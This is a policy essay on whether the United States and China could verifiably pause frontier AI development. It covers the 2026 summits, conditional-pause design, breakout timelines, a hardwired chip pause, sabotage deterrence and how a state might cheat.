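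The summit produced a modest agreement. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November, and that they would set up a channel for communicating about incidents (The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)). China confirmed the channel in its own statement. The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", whereas Beijing said only that it "attaches importance" to Trump's adoption of it (CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026)). The Trump administration now uses the term for AI in general, so the dialogue's name does not mean it will cover systems that greatly exceed human abilities.

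The accounts of the next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ more. Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Xinhua's version is broader than Bessent's, but it describes a proposal by Xi, not an agreement.

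Trump went further than Bessent and said he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He told NBC that they both favoured at least minimal safeguards. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions (HuffPost Greece, citing Reuters).

### What the two governments did

In these months the United States gave Beijing little reason to expect American restraint. After the September summit Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and that he would not open up American AI to China while the United States was leading (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He also said that working with Xi to govern AI would hurt American companies (KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). Days before the Shenzhen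 meeting, his administration moved to stop Chinese companies from remotely using advanced chips in several other countries (Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry*).

China's conduct is also hard to reconcile with Xi's language. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want to use AI to decide and act faster than their enemies. That gives commanders a reason to reduce the human involvement that Bessent says Xi endorsed. Bessent also said that Chinese companies were ordering few of the H200 chips they could still buy, because they were trying to build their own. They may want more reliable suppliers, but China would also be harder to hold to an agreement if it made its own chips.

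TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Neither government has given up anything it wanted. The Shenzhen understanding concerns who authorises military action and would not limit how fast either country builds superintelligence. Beijing has kept asking for talks that a government set on racing might avoid, which weakens Castro's flat prediction that China will race, but the record would be a poor basis for pausing alone.

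### What pause proposals ask of China

Supporters of a pause often reply that this uncertainty matters less than it seems, because they want both countries to stop. The main proposals only partly support this claim.

| Proposal | What it asks of China | Would America stop if China refused? |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter for a six-month pause, 2023 | A public and verifiable pause by "all key actors" | Unclear, since the letter does not name countries |
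| Statement on Superintelligence, 2025 | Nothing specific | Unclear |
| Draft international agreement, 2025 | Limits on training, tracking of its chips and a ban on dangerous research | No |
| Sanders–Casar bill, 2026 | A treaty, which the United States would seek | Yes |
| Hardwired pause, 2026 | No new training chips, a count of existing ones and strict monitoring of chip factories | No |

The objection that restraint would be unilateral applies to the bill's domestic ban, but not to the draft agreement or the hardwired pause. Realists who oppose the agreement or the pause have to argue that China would refuse to join, or would join and cheat.

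If the United States offered to stop when China did and China refused, American companies would not have to stop, so the United States would lose little. Washington could also make a firmer offer by pausing for three months and resuming unless China joined. That would use up at most three months of its lead and would show more about Chinese intentions than another summit would. The greater danger is that China would accept and then cheat, and an agreement has to be designed to deal with that.

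### Parts of a conditional pause

A conditional pause needs a trigger, an agreed event that starts it for both sides at once. The trigger might be the day when both countries have declared their large data centres and checked each other's lists. Without a trigger, the country that stops first risks falling behind while it waits for the other to stop.

Each side then needs a way to check whether the other is complying. AI Frontiers suggests that intelligence agencies could watch energy use and construction, outside auditors could check how data centres use their computing power, and mechanisms built into the chips could help enforce the limits. Satellite images could not show whether a data centre was training a forbidden model or serving customers, so an agreement would depend heavily on the auditors and the chips.

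Detection must also come early enough for the other side to respond. The violator's breakout time has to be longer than the total time the other side needs to notice the breach, confirm it, decide what to do and restart its own work. Counting only the time needed to notice the breach would make an agreement look safer than it is.

The last part is a right to resume development. If the agreement specifies in advance which responses each breach permits, the injured state can act without seeming to be the one that broke the deal. The responses should vary with the severity of the breach, for the same reason that Osgood wanted proportionate ones. An undeclared test computer might justify extra inspections, while a secret training run on the scale of a frontier model would justify resuming at once. If any breach ended the pause, a false alarm could restart the race.

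### An illustrative timeline

Suppose the United States and China both pause on 1 January 2028, when the United States is seven months ahead, and China secretly resumes a year later. Suppose also that AI progresses at a steady pace, so China gains one month on the United States for each month it cheats. The response times are invented.

| Date | Event | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | Both countries pause | 7 months |
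| 1 January 2029 | China secretly resumes | 7 months |
| 1 April 2029 | American intelligence detects the work | 4 months |
| 1 May 2029 | Washington confirms the breach and decides to resume | 3 months |
| 1 July 2029 | American companies restart training | 1 month |

The United States responds in six months and is still slightly ahead. If detection had taken nine months instead of three, China would have been five months ahead when American training restarted. Whether that mattered would depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. If it must be 12 months, China would need 19 months of undetected work to gain that lead, and the United States would have plenty of time to respond.

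China would be much less safe under the same agreement. If the United States cheated, it would already be seven months ahead and would need only five more to reach a decisive lead of 12 months. If China took six months to respond, the American lead would grow to 13 months and the response would come too late. To keep the lead to 11 months, China would have to detect the breach within one month instead of three.

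In this example China, as the laggard, takes the larger risk, although American officials tend to ask whether they could trust China. China may be willing to sign only if it gets better access than it gives, which Trump has ruled out for now. It can take some comfort from the realists' own premise about compliance, since reporters and employees would be more likely to expose a secret American programme than a secret Chinese one.

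The timeline no longer holds if AI is already accelerating its own development. If China cheated and its research ran three times as fast as before, six months would produce 18 months of progress, taking China from seven months behind to 11 months ahead. A conditional pause is therefore much safer if it begins before that acceleration does.

### The hardwired pause

One proposal from October 2026 is meant to lengthen breakout time by changing the hardware. Three professors at the University of California, Berkeley, who belong to the group behind it, described it in Mint. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Countries would gradually retire their existing training chips. People could keep using today's AI, but training a better one would be impractical. The professors think such a pause could last a decade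 or more.

Some inference-only chips would have a model's design and weights built permanently into their circuits. Such chips already exist but don't appeal much to buyers, because new models soon make the built-in one obsolete. A pause would remove that drawback. The professors would also allow scientific preserves under international control, where researchers could use training chips for declared work.

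The plan relies on the chip industry having few suppliers. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Shipping one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes, so a government could hardly buy one unnoticed. ASML gets its mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. Refined rare earths and high-purity quartz also come from only a few places.

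Evasion would be harder on a larger scale. A small model trained on a single computer might never be detected. But to go well beyond today's frontier models, the professors say, an evader would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince the world that the chips were for something else, such as profitable inference. If each chip and its cooling used 1.5 kilowatts, 300,000 of them would need roughly 450 megawatts, about the output of a medium-sized power station.

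Existing chips are the weak point, and the professors acknowledge that countries might not sustain a pause without a thorough census of them. The danger would grow over time. At first, both countries would have enough training chips to resume quickly. Years later, a country that had honestly scrapped its chips might need a long time to make more, while one that had hidden 300,000 could start at once. The hardwired pause makes cheating harder but weakens the right to resume, unless each side keeps a jointly guarded reserve of training chips.

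China might also object to how power over supplies is divided. The Netherlands and Germany are American allies, and Washington already uses controls on chipmaking equipment to hold China back. China has some leverage through its supplies of rare earths, and in September Washington and Beijing were still negotiating over American worries about them. But China hopes to escape American controls by developing its own training chips. It might accept an agreement that stopped this only if the United States gave up its advantage in those chips at the same time.

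### Threatening sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang offered a way to restrain rivals without trusting them in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect states to sabotage any rival that seems close to dominance through AI. A state could begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, bomb data centres. Knowing this, no state would try for dominance. They call the result mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

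This appeals to realists because it relies on fear rather than promises, and it would provide some of the enforcement that treaties lack. It could also support a conditional pause. In the timeline above, a cyberattack that set the Chinese project back six months would give the United States twice as long to respond.

The threat of sabotage works only if states can tell when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, argued in 2025 that they might miss a dangerous project or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Either error could be disastrous, and Karl Mueller's warning about attacks based on mistaken fears also applies. A state that expected sabotage would also have reason to bury its data centres, spread its work across many sites and hide its progress, which would make monitoring harder.

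Threats to attack a rival's project also have a credibility problem. Suppose an attack would cut a state's chance of subjugation from 40% to 10% but carry a 20% risk of nuclear war. A government that thought the two outcomes equally bad would attack, because its total risk would fall from 40% to 30%. If the attack would instead cut the chance of subjugation from 15% to 5%, the same government would hold back, because its total risk would rise from 15% to 25%. The threat is therefore least believable early in a project, when the chance of subjugation is still low and sabotage would be easiest. It becomes believable late, when the rival may have finished or moved its work out of reach.

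AI Frontiers discusses similar attacks but treats them as a reason not to race. It suggests that China might respond to an American superintelligence project with limited conventional strikes, or even a small nuclear one, hoping to stay below the threshold for full retaliation. Hendrycks and his co-authors count on fear of such attacks to keep the peace, but a government that misjudged the threshold could start a war that neither side wanted.

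Even successful deterrence would not solve the problem of control, because sabotage meant to keep a rival from dominating would not stop a dangerous system that nobody anticipates. Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that it was "hard to imagine" humanity keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times smarter than people, according to VOA.

### How a determined cheat could still win

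Realists can accept all these safeguards and still expect a rival to comply at first and cheat once the safeguards weaken. At the start of a pause, inspectors are alert and both sides can resume development quickly. After several years, governments may have cut the inspectors' budgets and companies may have moved their best researchers to other work, much as American readiness to test nuclear weapons declined between 1958 and 1961. Practising a restart regularly would help, though each exercise might look like preparation for a breach.

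Hidden progress in algorithms is harder to deal with. Better training methods reduce the number of chips an evader needs, and researchers can work on them with little equipment. If efficiency doubled every year, a training run that needed 300,000 chips at the start of a pause would need about 9,400 after five years and 300 after ten. The Berkeley professors say that how long a pause could last depends partly on gains in efficiency. Researchers would probably make slower gains than they do now, because they would have few training chips to experiment on. But even if efficiency doubled only every two years, the same run would need about 9,400 chips after ten years.

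A state could also stockpile better algorithms during a pause without training any large models. Suppose algorithms account for half of AI progress and a secret team improves them at a quarter of the normal pace. In four years it would accumulate the equivalent of six months of overall AI progress, nearly enough to cancel a seven-month lead when the pause ended. Draft agreements that ban dangerous research try to prevent this, but inspectors can't count ideas, and they would have trouble telling a mathematician who works on training methods from any other.

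According to AI Frontiers, imperfect verification would be enough, but that holds only if both governments fear losing control. Imperfect verification doesn't help against a government that would race if it could do so safely in secret. The statements from the 2026 summits do not show which kind of government China or the United States has.

Both governments would also have to let inspectors in. American officials accuse China of stealing models and smuggling chips, so they would suspect Chinese inspectors of spying. Chinese officials who see slowdown proposals as containment would suspect the Americans of looking for new ways to hold them back. The hardwired pause would ease this problem, because an inspector can count chips without reading the code that runs on them. But someone would still have to examine the chip designs and factories to confirm that the new chips could not train models,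 and both countries guard those closely.
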